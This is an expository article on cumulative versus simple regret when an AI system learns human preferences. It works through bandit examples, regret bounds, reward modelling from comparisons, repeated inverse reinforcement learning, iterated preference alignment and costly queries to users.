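# Cumulative regret when an AI system learns human preferences over time

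## Rounds, rewards, feedback and regret

Cumulative regret is the total a decision-maker loses while learning which choices are good. The idea comes from the mathematics of repeated decisions, and *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes medical trials as the original application. Patients who receive the worse drug while doctors are still comparing treatments are worse off, even if the trial ends with the right answer. The same measure applies to an AI system that acts for a person while learning what that person wants. Cumulative regret includes the losses made during learning, whereas one-shot evaluation scores only the final choice or policy, whose shortfall is called simple regret. Most of what researchers know about cumulative regret comes from proofs and small simulations, with little evidence so far from deployed systems.

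Suppose an assistant answers one question a day from the same user with a worked example, a brief answer or a list of links. The reward is 1 if the answer serves her by her own standards and 0 if it doesn't. Worked examples serve her on 80% of days, brief answers on 50% and links on 30%, but the assistant doesn't know these figures at the start. Each day is a round, and the number of days counted is the horizon, T. A policy is a rule that determines what the assistant does given what it has seen so far. "Always write a worked example" is a policy, and so is "repeat yesterday's style if she seemed pleased, otherwise switch".

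The reward is how good the answer was for the user, while feedback is whatever reaches the assistant: a thumbs-up, a complaint, an answer to a direct question (a query), or silence. If she reads a list of links, finds nothing useful and closes the window, she has lost the value of a good answer. That loss counts toward regret even though the assistant received no sign of it.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a setting where the reward is separate from the feedback the learner sees. In each round, a human asks for an option, a robot decides which option to carry out, and only the human experiences the reward. The robot sees only the requests but has to keep regret in the human's reward small. Training from human feedback is similar. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes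 a setting with no reward signal, where the agent sends queries to a person and each reply gives a hint about the reward. The system uses these replies to fit a reward model, which is an estimate of the reward. Because the estimate may be wrong, an assistant can keep scoring well on its reward model while its regret, which depends on the true reward, grows.

### The bandit and its regret

The simplest mathematical version of the assistant's problem is the multi-armed bandit, a repeated choice among options of unknown value. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently. In the basic version that Slivkins sets out, the agent has K options and T rounds. In each round, it picks one option and sees only that option's reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each option's rewards come independently from a fixed distribution.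 The agent's choices do not affect which options are available later.

This basic version makes the feedback identical to the reward, which is an optimistic assumption for an assistant with a human user. Even with such feedback, an assistant that always writes brief answers never learns whether worked examples would have been better. To find out, it has to spend some days trying options that may be worse.

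Write μ(a) for the mean reward of option a, and μ* for the highest of these means. If aₜ is the option chosen in round t, the regret after T rounds is

R(T) = Σₜ (μ* − μ(aₜ)), summed over t = 1, …, T.

The formula measures the agent against a standard called the comparator, which here is the best single option played every day. A comparator is needed because total reward alone is hard to interpret. An average reward of 0.5 is the best possible if no style works for the user more than half the time, but it is poor if the user could have had 0.8.

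Five days with the assistant might go as follows, with μ* = 0.8.

| Day | Option chosen | Feedback | Mean reward | Loss | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brief answer | Thumbs-up | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | Worked example | None | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | List of links | None | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | Brief answer | Thumbs-down | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | Worked example | Thumbs-up | 0.8 | 0 | 1.1 |

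The feedback did not show the week's largest loss, which came on day 3. On day 1, the user gave a thumbs-up, but the choice still added 0.3 to the regret because the formula uses the chosen option's mean reward, not the reward received that day. The brief answer happened to please her that day, but brief answers had a lower average reward.

Counting by option instead of by day gives the same total, and Chan and colleagues write regret both ways. An option's gap, Δ, is the difference between μ* and the option's mean. Brief answers have a gap of 0.3 and came up twice, and links have a gap of 0.5 and came up once, so the total is 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.1. To keep regret low, a policy has to limit how often it plays each inferior option, but it can play those with small gaps more often.

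### How fast the total grows

A regret of 1.1 after five days means little by itself. Theorists mostly study how total regret grows with the horizon, and three growth rates come up often.

| Growth | Total at T = 100 | Total at T = 10,000 | Average loss per round at T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 0.3 × T | 30 | 3,000 | 0.3 |
| Square-root, √T | 10 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Logarithmic, ln T | 4.6 | 9.2 | 0.0009 |

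The linear row shows the assistant that writes a brief answer every day and loses 0.3 a day forever. The other two rows are sublinear. Their totals keep rising, but the average loss per round goes to zero. Making the horizon a hundred times longer multiplies the square-root total by ten and only doubles the logarithmic one.

A policy can respond to feedback in every round and still have linear regret. Chan and colleagues give the example of "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats an option after a success and switches after a failure, so it uses only the latest result and never accumulates evidence. Suppose the assistant follows this rule with just two styles, worked examples and brief answers, and sees each reward. On average, it switches away from worked examples after one in five of the days it uses them, and from brief answers after one in two, so in the long run it spends two days in seven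 on brief answers. Its regret grows by about 0.086 a day, reaching roughly 8.6 after 100 days and 857 after 10,000.

The 8.6 is also lower than the 10 in the square-root row. Growth rates describe regret over long horizons, but over short ones the constant in front can matter more. A policy with regret of 10 × ln T has a regret of 46 after 100 rounds, compared with 10 for √T, and falls below √T only after about 8,000 rounds. The growth rate alone is therefore a poor guide to total regret for a user who will keep the assistant for three months.

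To reliably tell apart two options with gap Δ, a policy must try the worse one on the order of log(T)/Δ² times. Halving the gap quadruples the trials, because averages of noisy results converge slowly. Each trial of the worse option adds Δ to the regret, so regret grows logarithmically, on the order of log(T)/Δ. UCB1, which Slivkins analyses, achieves regret of this order. It takes each option's average so far, adds an allowance that shrinks as trials of that option accumulate, and picks the option with the highest sum. It therefore retries an option either because the option has done well or because it has rarely been tested.

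A policy that fixes its testing schedule in advance does worse. Slivkins analyzes "explore-first", which tries every option N times and then commits to the apparent winner. Raising N adds regret during testing but makes a bad commitment less likely. Even with the best N, the upper bound on regret grows roughly as T to the power 2/3, which is about 22 at T = 100 and 464 at T = 10,000, leaving out constants and logarithms.

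### One user, the worst user, the average user

R(T) varies from run to run because the assistant's choices depend on random rewards and sometimes on its own randomisation. Expected regret is the average of R(T) over this randomness, with the user's true values (0.8, 0.5 and 0.3) held fixed. A bad policy can have low expected regret for one particular set of true values. The ENS Lyon chapter *Multi-armed bandits and beyond* gives the example of a policy that always picks option 1, which has zero regret when option 1 is best and regret that grows linearly with T otherwise.

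Worst-case regret guards against this. It is the highest expected regret over all the truths that the problem allows, and it behaves differently from regret under one truth. The University of Washington's *bandit notes* contain a bound that makes the difference easy to compute. With a single gap Δ, expected regret is at most the smaller of two amounts:

T × Δ, and Δ + (8/Δ) × ln(4T).

T × Δ is what the agent would lose by choosing wrongly every time, and the other amount is what it would lose while learning which choice is better. For T = 10,000, the bound is about 283 when the gap is 0.3. It is only 10 when the gap is 0.001, because a user who barely cares which style she gets cannot lose much. The bound peaks at about 921 for a gap near 0.09, which is small enough to be hard to detect but large enough for wrong choices to add up.

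The gap that causes the most regret shrinks as the horizon grows, and at a million rounds it is about 0.011. Because the worst-case user changes with the horizon, the same policy can have logarithmic regret for every fixed user and square-root regret in the worst case. No policy can do much better than the square-root rate in the worst case, because for every policy and every horizon, some user's true preferences make expected regret at least on the order of √(KT).

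Bayesian regret takes an average where worst-case regret takes a maximum. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible truths, and weights the expected regret under each truth by its probability. To see how far apart the two can be, let there be two kinds of user. Kind A does best with brief answers and kind B with worked examples, with a gap of 0.3 for both. One policy writes brief answers every day. The other alternates between the styles for 20 days and then keeps the better one, and for simplicity assume that it always identifies the better one correctly, which 20 days would not quite guarantee. Over 100 days:

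| Policy | Regret, user A | Regret, user B | Worst case | Bayesian, if 90% of users are A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always brief | 0 | 30 | 30 | 3 |
| Alternate, then commit | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The two policies have the same Bayesian regret, but their worst-case regret differs by a factor of ten. If 99% of users were of kind A, the policy that never learns would have lower average regret (0.3 against 3), but the remaining 1% of users would bear it.

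So a guarantee in one sense does not always imply a guarantee in another. A worst-case bound holds for every user and therefore for every average over users. A Bayesian bound protects individual users much less, since an average regret of 3 still allows a regret of 30 for any user with a prior probability of one in ten, as happens in the table. A logarithmic bound for one fixed truth has a constant that contains 1/Δ and grows without limit as the gap Δ shrinks, so it gives a useful worst-case bound only when combined with the T × Δ cap.

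Lower bounds on worst-case regret do not always apply to Bayesian regret either. The √(KT) floor holds for the worst truth, but Atsidakou, Kveton and colleagues (2023) prove in *Finite-Time Logarithmic Bayes Regret Upper Bounds* that Bayesian regret can grow much more slowly, on the order of log² T, when the rewards and the prior are Gaussian and the agent knows the prior. They bound the regret for a fixed truth and then average over the random gap Δ. A rough calculation shows where the square comes from. If the prior spreads gaps evenly between 0 and 1, averaging log(T)/Δ over all gaps above 1/√T contributes another factor of log T. Users with smaller gaps are harder to learn about, but they are so rare under this prior that they add almost nothing. The bound shrinks toward zero as the prior narrows to a single truth.

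All of this assumes that the prior is right. According to Slivkins, the main drawbacks of the Bayesian approach are that the assumption of a random draw from a known distribution may be very idealised and that the agent may not fully know the true prior. The assumption is tolerable for an assistant whose designers have data on many earlier users, but for a new kind of user the prior is close to a guess. Some priors that statisticians choose in order to assume as little as possible do not add up to a total probability of one, and Bayesian regret is undefined for these, according to *A General Recipe for the Analysis of Randomized Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithms* (2023).

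### From comparisons to rewards

People often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to rate one on a scale, so a large part of the work on human preferences needs a rule that connects choices to rewards. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that a person prefers option 1 to option 2 with probability

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and the probability climbs towards one as option 1 pulls ahead. For the assistant's user, put in the mean rewards of the worked example (0.8) and the brief answer (0.5). The difference is 0.3, and 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3)) is about 0.57. Shown both styles side by side, she picks the worked example 57 times in 100.

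To fit a reward model, the system applies the formula in reverse, finding the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. This method is called maximum likelihood. With two options and a count of 57 to 43, the estimated difference in reward is ln(57/43), or about 0.28. The count is weak evidence of a difference, since a fair coin produces 57 or more heads in 100 tosses nearly one time in ten. For language models and robots, practitioners use the same method to fit a neural network to many comparisons at once. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the fitted function is a surrogate for the true reward, and that practitioners tacitly assume both lead to the same best policy.

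Only the difference r₁ − r₂ enters the formula. Rewards of 5.8 and 5.5 would produce the same choice probabilities as 0.8 and 0.5, so no number of comparisons could distinguish them. This doesn't affect regret, which also consists of differences between rewards. The size of a difference does matter. Under the model, a gap of 3 instead of 0.3 would mean that she picks the worked example 95 times in 100, so the consistency of her choices is the only measure of how strong her preference is.

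## One-shot evaluation and cumulative regret compared

If a learner recommends option â when testing ends, its simple regret is μ* − μ(â). An assistant that settles on brief answers has a simple regret of 0.3, whether its tests annoyed the user on 3 days or 300.

Best-option identification is stricter because it scores only whether â is the best option, so it is measured by the learner's probability of error. Sample complexity is the number of rounds a learner needs before its recommended option or policy is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. Theorists call this the (ε, δ)-PAC framework, for "probably approximately correct". When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the probability of error is an upper bound on simple regret, according to *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022). The bound can be very loose. A learner that cannot separate two styles with a gap of 0.001 picks the wrong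 one about half the time but loses almost no reward. This is one reason Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz work with simple regret in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (2008).

The usual tests of a trained language model are also one-shot evaluations. Developers freeze the model, run it on prompts held out from training, and report its average reward or its win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which judges prefer its answer to a baseline's. The best achievable average reward is the same for every model on the same prompts, so ranking models by held-out reward is the same as ranking them by simple regret, provided that the held-out reward is the true one. A win rate is less informative because it compares the model with the baseline and doesn't show how far the model is from the best policy. Neither score includes what people lost while earlier versions of the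 model were learning from them.

Leaving out those losses is reasonable for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on a fixed set of comparisons. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, points out that the learner does not act while people supply the comparisons. Kang therefore measures the regret of a single decision by the fitted model, or the number of comparisons needed to bring that regret below a target. This criterion, temperature-zero regret, is closely related to simple regret.

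### Two answer styles over 1,000 rounds

Suppose an assistant has two answer styles, which satisfy the user 80% and 60% of the time, and it sees after each of 1,000 rounds whether she was satisfied. Testing the styles equally uses each one 500 times, for an expected regret of 500 × 0.2 = 100. The two observed success rates then differ by 0.2 on average, with a standard error of about 0.028, so the worse style has the higher observed rate only about once in a trillion runs. Far fewer rounds would be enough for most purposes. By the same calculation, 54 trials of each style reduce the chance of error to 1%, with an expected regret of about 11.

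A learner that adapts can also use all 1,000 rounds and lose much less than 100. In 1985, the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a lower bound on the regret of any policy that performs well whatever the true rewards are. Garivier and Cappé (2011), in *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond*, give its form for rewards of 0 or 1. As T grows, expected regret is at least about

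ln(T) × Σₐ Δ(a) / d(μ(a), μ*), summed over the inferior options a,

where d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence d measures how quickly trials show that an option with success rate p does not have success rate q. An option that succeeds 80% of the time will look like a 60% option over N trials with a probability of roughly exp(−N × d(0.6, 0.8)). For a different user, the apparently worse style might succeed slightly more than 80% of the time and therefore be the best. If the assistant gives up on that style after N poor results, she loses a little in nearly every later round. To stop her expected loss from growing in proportion to T, the assistant must keep the probability of this mistake to about 1/T. That requires N × d to be about ln T, so N is about ln(T)/d.

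For the two styles, d(0.6, 0.8) is 0.105 and ln 1,000 is 6.9, which gives about 66 trials of the worse style. Each trial adds 0.2 to cumulative regret, for a total of about 13.

The KL-UCB algorithm, which Garivier and Cappé analyze, reaches this bound in the long run for rewards of 0 or 1. In round t, it finds the highest success rate q for each option that is compatible with the results so far, meaning that N × d(observed rate, q) is at most ln t. It then plays the option with the highest q. After 66 trials with a 60% success rate, the worse style's q in round 1,000 is almost exactly 0.8, and that style no longer looks as if it might be the best.

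Older guarantees are much weaker. The original bound for UCB1 has a leading term of 8 ln(T)/Δ, which here is 276, more than the 200 that would be lost by choosing the worse style in every round.

The figure of 13 describes how regret grows over long horizons, and at T = 1,000 it is neither a lower bound nor a prediction. If someone who knew the gap and the horizon told the assistant to test each style 45 times and then commit to the one that did better, its expected loss would be about 12. Garivier and Cappé simulated two options with success rates of 0.9 and 0.8 and found that KL-UCB chose the worse one clearly less often than the formula predicts at horizons up to 20,000. They also warn that regret varies widely between runs. In most runs the loss is on the order of ln T, but in a few the best option starts badly and the learner neglects it for a very long time. Because these runs are rare,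 averages over 1,000 or fewer simulations were unreliable, so Garivier and Cappé used 50,000.

| | Equal testing | Efficient learner |
|---|---|---|
| Trials of the worse style | 500 | 66 |
| Loss over 1,000 rounds | 100 | 13 |
| Chance of recommending the worse style | about 1 in a trillion | about 1 in 1,700 |

The last entry treats the 66 trials as fixed in advance, which is optimistic because an unlucky learner stops testing the better style. If that assumption held, the efficient learner's simple regret would be about 0.00012. If the developers then froze the recommended style permanently, equal testing would need about 700,000 further rounds to make up for its extra 87 units of regret.

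### Why low cumulative regret slows the final choice

Bubeck and colleagues prove that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose a policy guarantees that its expected cumulative regret grows no faster than some function B(T), up to a constant that may depend on the true rewards. Then, whatever rule the learner uses for its recommendation, its expected simple regret is at least

(Δ/2) × exp(−D × B(T)),

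where Δ is the gap between the two best options and D is a constant that depends on the options. The smaller the cumulative regret, the higher this floor. The theorem covers sets of at least three options with rewards of 0 or 1 and distinct success rates below 1, so it does not apply directly to the two styles above. It also holds only for some ordering of the options, because a policy that always plays option 1 may happen to be right.

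The earlier assistant, whose worked examples, brief answers and lists of links succeed 80%, 50% and 30% of the time, illustrates the proof. Suppose worked examples never succeed for another user, but the other two rates are the same. Brief answers are best for her, so each worked example adds 0.5 to the regret and each list of links adds 0.2. A policy whose regret for her is at most B therefore gives her, on average, at most 2B worked examples and at most 5B lists of links.

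Worked examples and links might both fail every time for the real user by bad luck, with probability at least about 0.2^(2B) × 0.7^(5B), or 0.0067^B. When this happens, the policy's data don't distinguish her best style from her worst. Averaged over the possible orderings of the styles, the policy then recommends a wrong one at least half the time, and a wrong recommendation has a regret of at least 0.3. Expected simple regret is therefore at least 0.15 × 0.0067^B for some ordering.

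If B grows like c × ln T, that floor falls like T^(−5c). The simple regret of equal testing falls exponentially, by a factor of roughly exp(−0.03) per round for these three styles, so it eventually drops below any power of T. To reach the exponential rate, a learner must give every option a constant share of the rounds, but a learner with logarithmic regret gives each inferior option only on the order of ln T trials.

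Bubeck and colleagues say that the theorem should be read as a result for large T. They show, in theory and in simulations, that policies designed for low cumulative regret can have lower simple regret than equal testing at small or moderate horizons. Equal testing keeps using rounds on options that are obviously poor. With twenty styles and 1,000 rounds, it gives each style 50 trials, however poor its early results.

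A learner judged only on its final choice can avoid this waste too. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes a strategy whose simple regret falls roughly like exp(−c × T/(H ln K)), where H is the sum of 1/Δ² over the inferior options. If one of the nineteen inferior styles has a gap of 0.1 and the other eighteen have gaps of 0.5, then H is 172 and H ln K is about 515. The corresponding figure for equal testing is K divided by the smallest squared gap, or 2,000, so equal testing needs about four times as many rounds, ignoring constants.

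The conflict also nearly disappears in the worst case. Bubeck and colleagues show that, over all possible truths, simple regret is at most on the order of √(K ln K / T) for equal testing and √(K ln T / T) for a UCB policy that recommends its most-played option. No learner can do better than the order of √(K/T), so both methods are within logarithmic factors of the best possible. They differ widely only for a fixed truth whose gaps are large compared with 1/√T.

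### From low average loss to a good final policy

Low cumulative regret guarantees a reasonably good final choice. After T rounds, the system can pick one uniformly at random and recommend the option played in it, a method called online-to-batch conversion. Because each round is equally likely to be picked, the expected simple regret equals the expected cumulative regret divided by T. Any policy with sublinear regret therefore yields a recommendation whose expected simple regret goes to zero as T grows, as long as the later rounds resemble the earlier ones.

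For the efficient learner with two styles, the conversion gives 13/1,000 = 0.013, a hundred times worse than the 0.00012 estimated above for recommending the style with the better record. The random pick discards most of what the learner has found out. However, the conversion's guarantee covers every policy with low regret, without a separate analysis of how each policy's final recommendation behaves.

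The conversion does not work in the other direction, because a good final choice does not limit the losses that came before it. Equal testing has almost no simple regret after 1,000 rounds but a cumulative regret of 100. Adding up the simple regret of every interim recommendation does not bound cumulative regret either. By round 200, the equal tester would nearly always recommend the 80% style, but it still gives the user the 60% style in every second round. Bubeck and colleagues likewise separate the option a learner plays in a round from the option it recommends after that round.

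A learner that stops testing and acts on its recommendation is following the explore-first policy. Its cumulative regret grows as T^(2/3), faster than the √T that a policy can reach by testing and using its options at the same time.

### Paid testers and people who bear the errors

Bubeck and colleagues contrast medical trials with the testing of cosmetics. In a trial for a severe disease, the test subjects are also the people to be cured, so cumulative regret is the right measure. A cosmetics company tests several formulas for a cream before it sells one. It wants to find the best product, and the losses during testing are irrelevant.

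The right measure for an AI developer depends on whose feedback the assistant learns from. If the developer pays testers a fixed fee to compare answers before release, a poor answer costs it no more than a good one. It can use simple regret to measure the quality of the final result and sample complexity to decide how many comparisons to buy. If the assistant instead learns from people who rely on its tax or medical answers, those people are harmed by the poor answers it tries while learning, and only cumulative regret includes that harm.

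A small simple regret can still add up to a large loss after release. If developers freeze a policy with a simple regret of 0.01 and it serves a million requests, its users lose 10,000 units. Cumulative regret over the product's life is this loss plus the loss during learning, so how much to experiment depends on how many requests the final policy will serve.

The trade-off is sharper for contextual bandits, in which the agent sees some features of each user before it acts and must learn which options suit which users. *Proportional Response* (Krishnamurthy, Athey and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm with a tuning parameter ω, which ranges from 1 to the number of options K. In the most favorable cases, simple regret is smaller than the best worst-case rate by a factor of up to √ω, while cumulative regret is larger than its own worst-case rate by a factor of √ω. The paper also proves that,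 on problems where the best option beats the next by 0.24 for every user, any algorithm that improves simple regret by √ω must let cumulative regret rise by about the same factor.

This particular conflict does not arise in bandits without context, where a learner can test the remaining options equally and drop each one once it is clearly inferior. This method beats the worst-case rates for both kinds of regret. The tension that Bubeck and colleagues found remains, but it concerns how far below the worst-case rate simple regret can go.

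These rates suggest a rough rule for choosing ω. Suppose an experiment on T users has a usual cumulative regret of C, so that the final policy's usual loss per user is about C/T, and that policy then serves M people. The total loss is about √ω × C during the experiment plus (M/T) × C/√ω afterwards, which is smallest when ω = M/T. If the final policy will serve nine times as many people as the experiment, ω should be about 9 (provided there are at least nine options). Compared with ω = 1, the experiment's users then lose three times as much, later users lose a third as much, and the total falls from 10C to 6C. The calculation ignores constants, assumes the favorable case, and treats a unit of loss as equally bad for everyone.

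### When the tasks change

One-shot evaluation is less informative when the final policy faces different kinds of tasks from those the learner faced. Inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent watches a person act and infers the reward that would make those actions best, shows why. Kaufmann and colleagues note that rewards generally cannot be identified robustly from such demonstrations.

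*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an agent that acts for the same person in a series of tasks. The reward in each task has two parts: a task reward that the agent knows, and an intrinsic reward θ that is unknown to the agent and the same in every task. For a self-driving car, the task reward might be for parking in a space, while θ covers the principles of good driving. A car that has only the task reward might park perfectly in the space but block in the cars next to it.

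A single task cannot identify the intrinsic rewards θ, because infinitely many values of θ lead to the same best behavior. Suppose a user always picks a worked example over a brief answer, with no noise in her choices. Her intrinsic reward might be 0.8 for the worked example and either 0.5 or 0.1 for the brief answer. Unlike the noisy choices of the Bradley–Terry model, her choices don't show how strong her preference is. An assistant that guesses the wrong one of these two values still behaves perfectly on this task and would pass any evaluation on it. But when she is in a hurry, a brief answer is worth an extra 0.4. She then wants the brief answer if its intrinsic reward is 0.5 (0.9 against 0.8), but still wants the worked example if it is 0.1 (0.5 against 0.8).

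If the agent can choose its tasks, it can vary the known bonus and watch when the person's choice flips, as in a binary search. Eight demonstrations narrow an unknown value between −1 and 1 to within 0.01. Amin and colleagues prove that on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations are enough to identify the whole intrinsic reward to accuracy ε, up to a constant that never affects behavior. The number does not depend on how many situations the reward covers, because each demonstration reveals the person's choice in all of them at once.

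Real users bring their own tasks, so the agent may never identify θ. If the same task keeps recurring, for example, the agent can keep copying the first demonstration and learn nothing more, but it makes no further mistakes. Amin and colleagues therefore count mistakes. In each task, the agent proposes a policy and the user checks it. If the policy's loss exceeds ε, it counts as a mistake and the user demonstrates the right behavior.

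The agent keeps an ellipsoid of intrinsic rewards that are still possible and acts as if the center were the truth. Every mistake rules out at least half of the ellipsoid, and the agent then fits the smallest new ellipsoid around what remains. If θ has d components, the volume shrinks each time by a factor of at least exp(1/(2(d + 1))), but it can't shrink to nothing, because the rewards very close to the truth always survive. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

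2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d/ε),

however many tasks there are and even if an adversary picks them. With five components and ε = 0.1, that is about 270. Amin and colleagues also prove that an adversary can force any agent to make on the order of d × log(1/ε) mistakes.

A mistake bound is close to a bound on cumulative regret, but it leaves out losses below ε. If the loss on each task is at most 1, regret over T tasks is at most the number of mistakes plus ε × T. For T = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, this gives 270 + 1,000 = 1,270, most of it from losses too small to count as mistakes. Lowering ε to 0.001 raises the mistake bound to only about 546 and cuts ε × T to 10, but the person would then have to notice losses as small as 0.001 in every task. Amin and colleagues suggest that a loss the person fails to notice should not count as a mistake. Cumulative regret does count it, so an agent could make very few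 mistakes by their definition and still accumulate large regret.

The bound also gets much worse if the person shows single examples of good behavior, which is more realistic than showing a complete policy. The number of mistakes then grows roughly like d²/ε², and the easy fix of lowering ε no longer works. Both bounds also assume that the person always demonstrates the best behavior and never changes her mind.

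### When developers repeat the alignment step

Repeating a training step can also separate the one-shot result from what happens over time. Developers often collect comparisons between a model's own answers, train on them, release the new model and collect again. Chen, He and colleagues analyze this loop in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026). Their main example is Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a method that raises the probability that the policy's answer beats a sampled answer, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. A single step has an exact solution:

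new probability of answer i ∝ reference probability of i × exp(β × wᵢ),

where wᵢ is the average probability that i beats an answer from the sampling distribution, and a larger β means a weaker penalty.

Even one step can rank an answer above another that beats it head to head. Suppose answer A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. If the comparisons sample all three answers equally, A's average win rate is 0.51 and B's is 0.65, so B gets the highest probability. Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed way of sampling avoids such cases for every set of preferences.

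In the repeated version, λ is the share of sampling that comes from the current model, and α is the weight of the current model in the next reference policy. When preferences are consistent and strong enough to give a clear order, repetition concentrates the policy on the top answer. For example, with β = 1 and the user who picks a worked example over a brief answer 57% of the time, one step from an even split gives worked examples a probability of 52%. If each new model becomes the next reference (α = 1), this small advantage accumulates, and the probability reaches about 98% after 50 steps.

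Whether that is a loss depends on whose preferences the 57% describes. If it describes one user whose average rewards are 0.8 and 0.5, the expected loss per round falls from 0.14 to 0.007, so the concentration is an improvement. If it describes a population in which 57% of people always want worked examples and the rest always want brief answers, nearly half the users get the wrong style almost every time. A win rate measured after the first step would not distinguish these cases.

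Circular preferences, as in rock, paper, scissors, can prevent the policy from converging. Suppose that each of three answers beats the next one 80% of the time, all samples come from the current model, and α is 0.5. The conditions that Chen and colleagues derive then guarantee convergence when β is below about 1.9 and imply oscillation when β is above 5. Mixing in older data or keeping a fixed reference policy makes convergence easier.

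The experiments support the theory but are small. They used tables of preferences among four answers, built from human ratings in the public HelpSteer dataset, and ran the update formula on these tables for 3,000 steps without training any language model. Only 118 of the 5,042 tables contained cycles, partly because the construction method picked one rated quality at random for each pair of answers.

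*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) finds that most of the benefit of repetition may come in the first two steps when preferences are weak and nearly free of cycles. This result is more reassuring than the collapse Chen and colleagues describe, largely because the reference policy stays fixed in this analysis. With a fixed reference, the worked examples in the case above would stay at 52% however often the developers repeated the step.

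## Regret when the reward is hidden and questions cost something

In an ordinary bandit, the agent sees an option's reward as soon as it tries that option. An assistant often sees only the outcome, such as a formal email draft, and has to ask the user whether she wanted it that way. Each question takes some of her time, so asking adds to regret now to reduce it later. In *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, Jeon and Van Roy (2024) give a small model of this trade-off called the bandit alignment problem.

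### The bandit alignment problem

In each round, the agent either acts on its environment or asks a person a question. It doesn't know φ, which determines how likely each environment action is to lead to each outcome. It also doesn't know θ, which represents the person's preferences and determines how she answers. The agent observes an outcome after acting on the environment, or an answer after asking a question. It earns a reward that depends on what it did, what it observed and θ, but it never observes this reward.

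The person doesn't have to know φ either. Jeon and Van Roy contrast their model with an older one, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In that model, a robot and a human pursue a reward that only the human knows, and both already know how the environment behaves.

The regret of a policy π is

R(π, T) = Σₜ E[R* − Rₜ₊₁], summed over t = 0, …, T − 1,

where Rₜ₊₁ is the reward for the action in round t and R* is the expected reward of the best action for someone who knows both φ and θ. Queries need no separate term because their cost is a negative reward. The expectation also averages over φ and θ, which come from a prior, so this is Bayesian regret.

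Jeon and Van Roy work through one case, the beta-Bernoulli problem. The agent has N arms (the usual bandit term for options) and one query about each arm. Pulling an arm gives outcome 1 with probability φ and outcome 0 otherwise, and the query about that arm gets the answer 1 with probability θ. Each arm has its own φ and θ, all independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A query earns −1. An arm earns θ if the outcome is 1 and 1 − θ if it is 0, so its average reward is

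φθ + (1 − φ)(1 − θ).

Suppose one arm is a template for the user's emails. The drafts come out formal 90% of the time, and she wants them formal 80% of the time. The arm is then worth 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If she wanted formal drafts only 20% of the time, the same template would be worth 0.26, though the agent would see the same drafts. Jeon and Van Roy chose this reward function because it makes the agent learn about the environment and the person together, and they don't claim that it is realistic.

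The paper's printed definition of R* mistakenly conditions on θ alone. Someone who knew every θ but no φ would expect 0.5 from each arm, so an agent that never asked anything would have zero regret. Elsewhere in the paper, the optimal action depends on both θ and φ, and only that reading fits the results.

### The cost of asking with 16 arms

Jeon and Van Roy's simulation uses 16 arms. An agent that never asks may learn every φ exactly, but it still expects only 0.5 from each arm because it doesn't know which outcomes the person prefers. With u = 2φ − 1 and v = 2θ − 1, an arm's average reward is (1 + uv)/2, and numerical integration over the prior gives about 0.80 for the best of the 16. Never asking therefore loses about 0.30 a round, and a query loses about 1.80.

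One policy in the simulation explores for 3,200 rounds and then commits to what looks best. While exploring, it always takes the action it has taken least often, so it uses each of the 16 arms and 16 queries 100 times. The 1,600 queries add about 2,890 to its regret and the 1,600 pulls add about 490, for a total of about 3,400. An agent that never asked would have accumulated about 970 over the same rounds. After exploring, the policy closes this gap of 2,400 by at most 0.30 a round, so it needs about 7,900 more rounds to catch up even if it picks the best arm every time.

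The system will sometimes pick the wrong arm. After 100 observations of each φ and θ, the estimated difference between two good arms has a standard error of about 0.05, while the best arm leads the runner-up by about 0.09 on average. By a rough calculation, wrong choices lose 0.005 a round. This loss falls to about 0.001 after 16,000 rounds of exploration, the other length that Jeon and Van Roy tried.

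| Rounds in total | Never ask | Explore for 3,200 | Explore for 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 970 | 3,400 | 3,400 |
| 11,000 | 3,300 | 3,400 | 11,600 |
| 100,000 | 30,400 | 3,900 | 17,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 304,000 | 8,400 | 18,000 |

Never asking is the best of these three policies for a user who will make only 3,000 requests, but by far the worst for one who will make a million.

### Why common policies have linear regret

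An agent that asks one question every 100 rounds, however much it already knows, loses about 1.8 per question, or about 18,000 over a million rounds. Jeon and Van Roy prove that regret grows linearly for any fixed interval between questions, and also for methods such as epsilon-greedy, which keep trying every action with at least some fixed probability. An agent can avoid this by waiting longer and longer between questions. If it asks in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it asks only 1,000 questions in a million rounds, and the average loss per round from asking them approaches zero.

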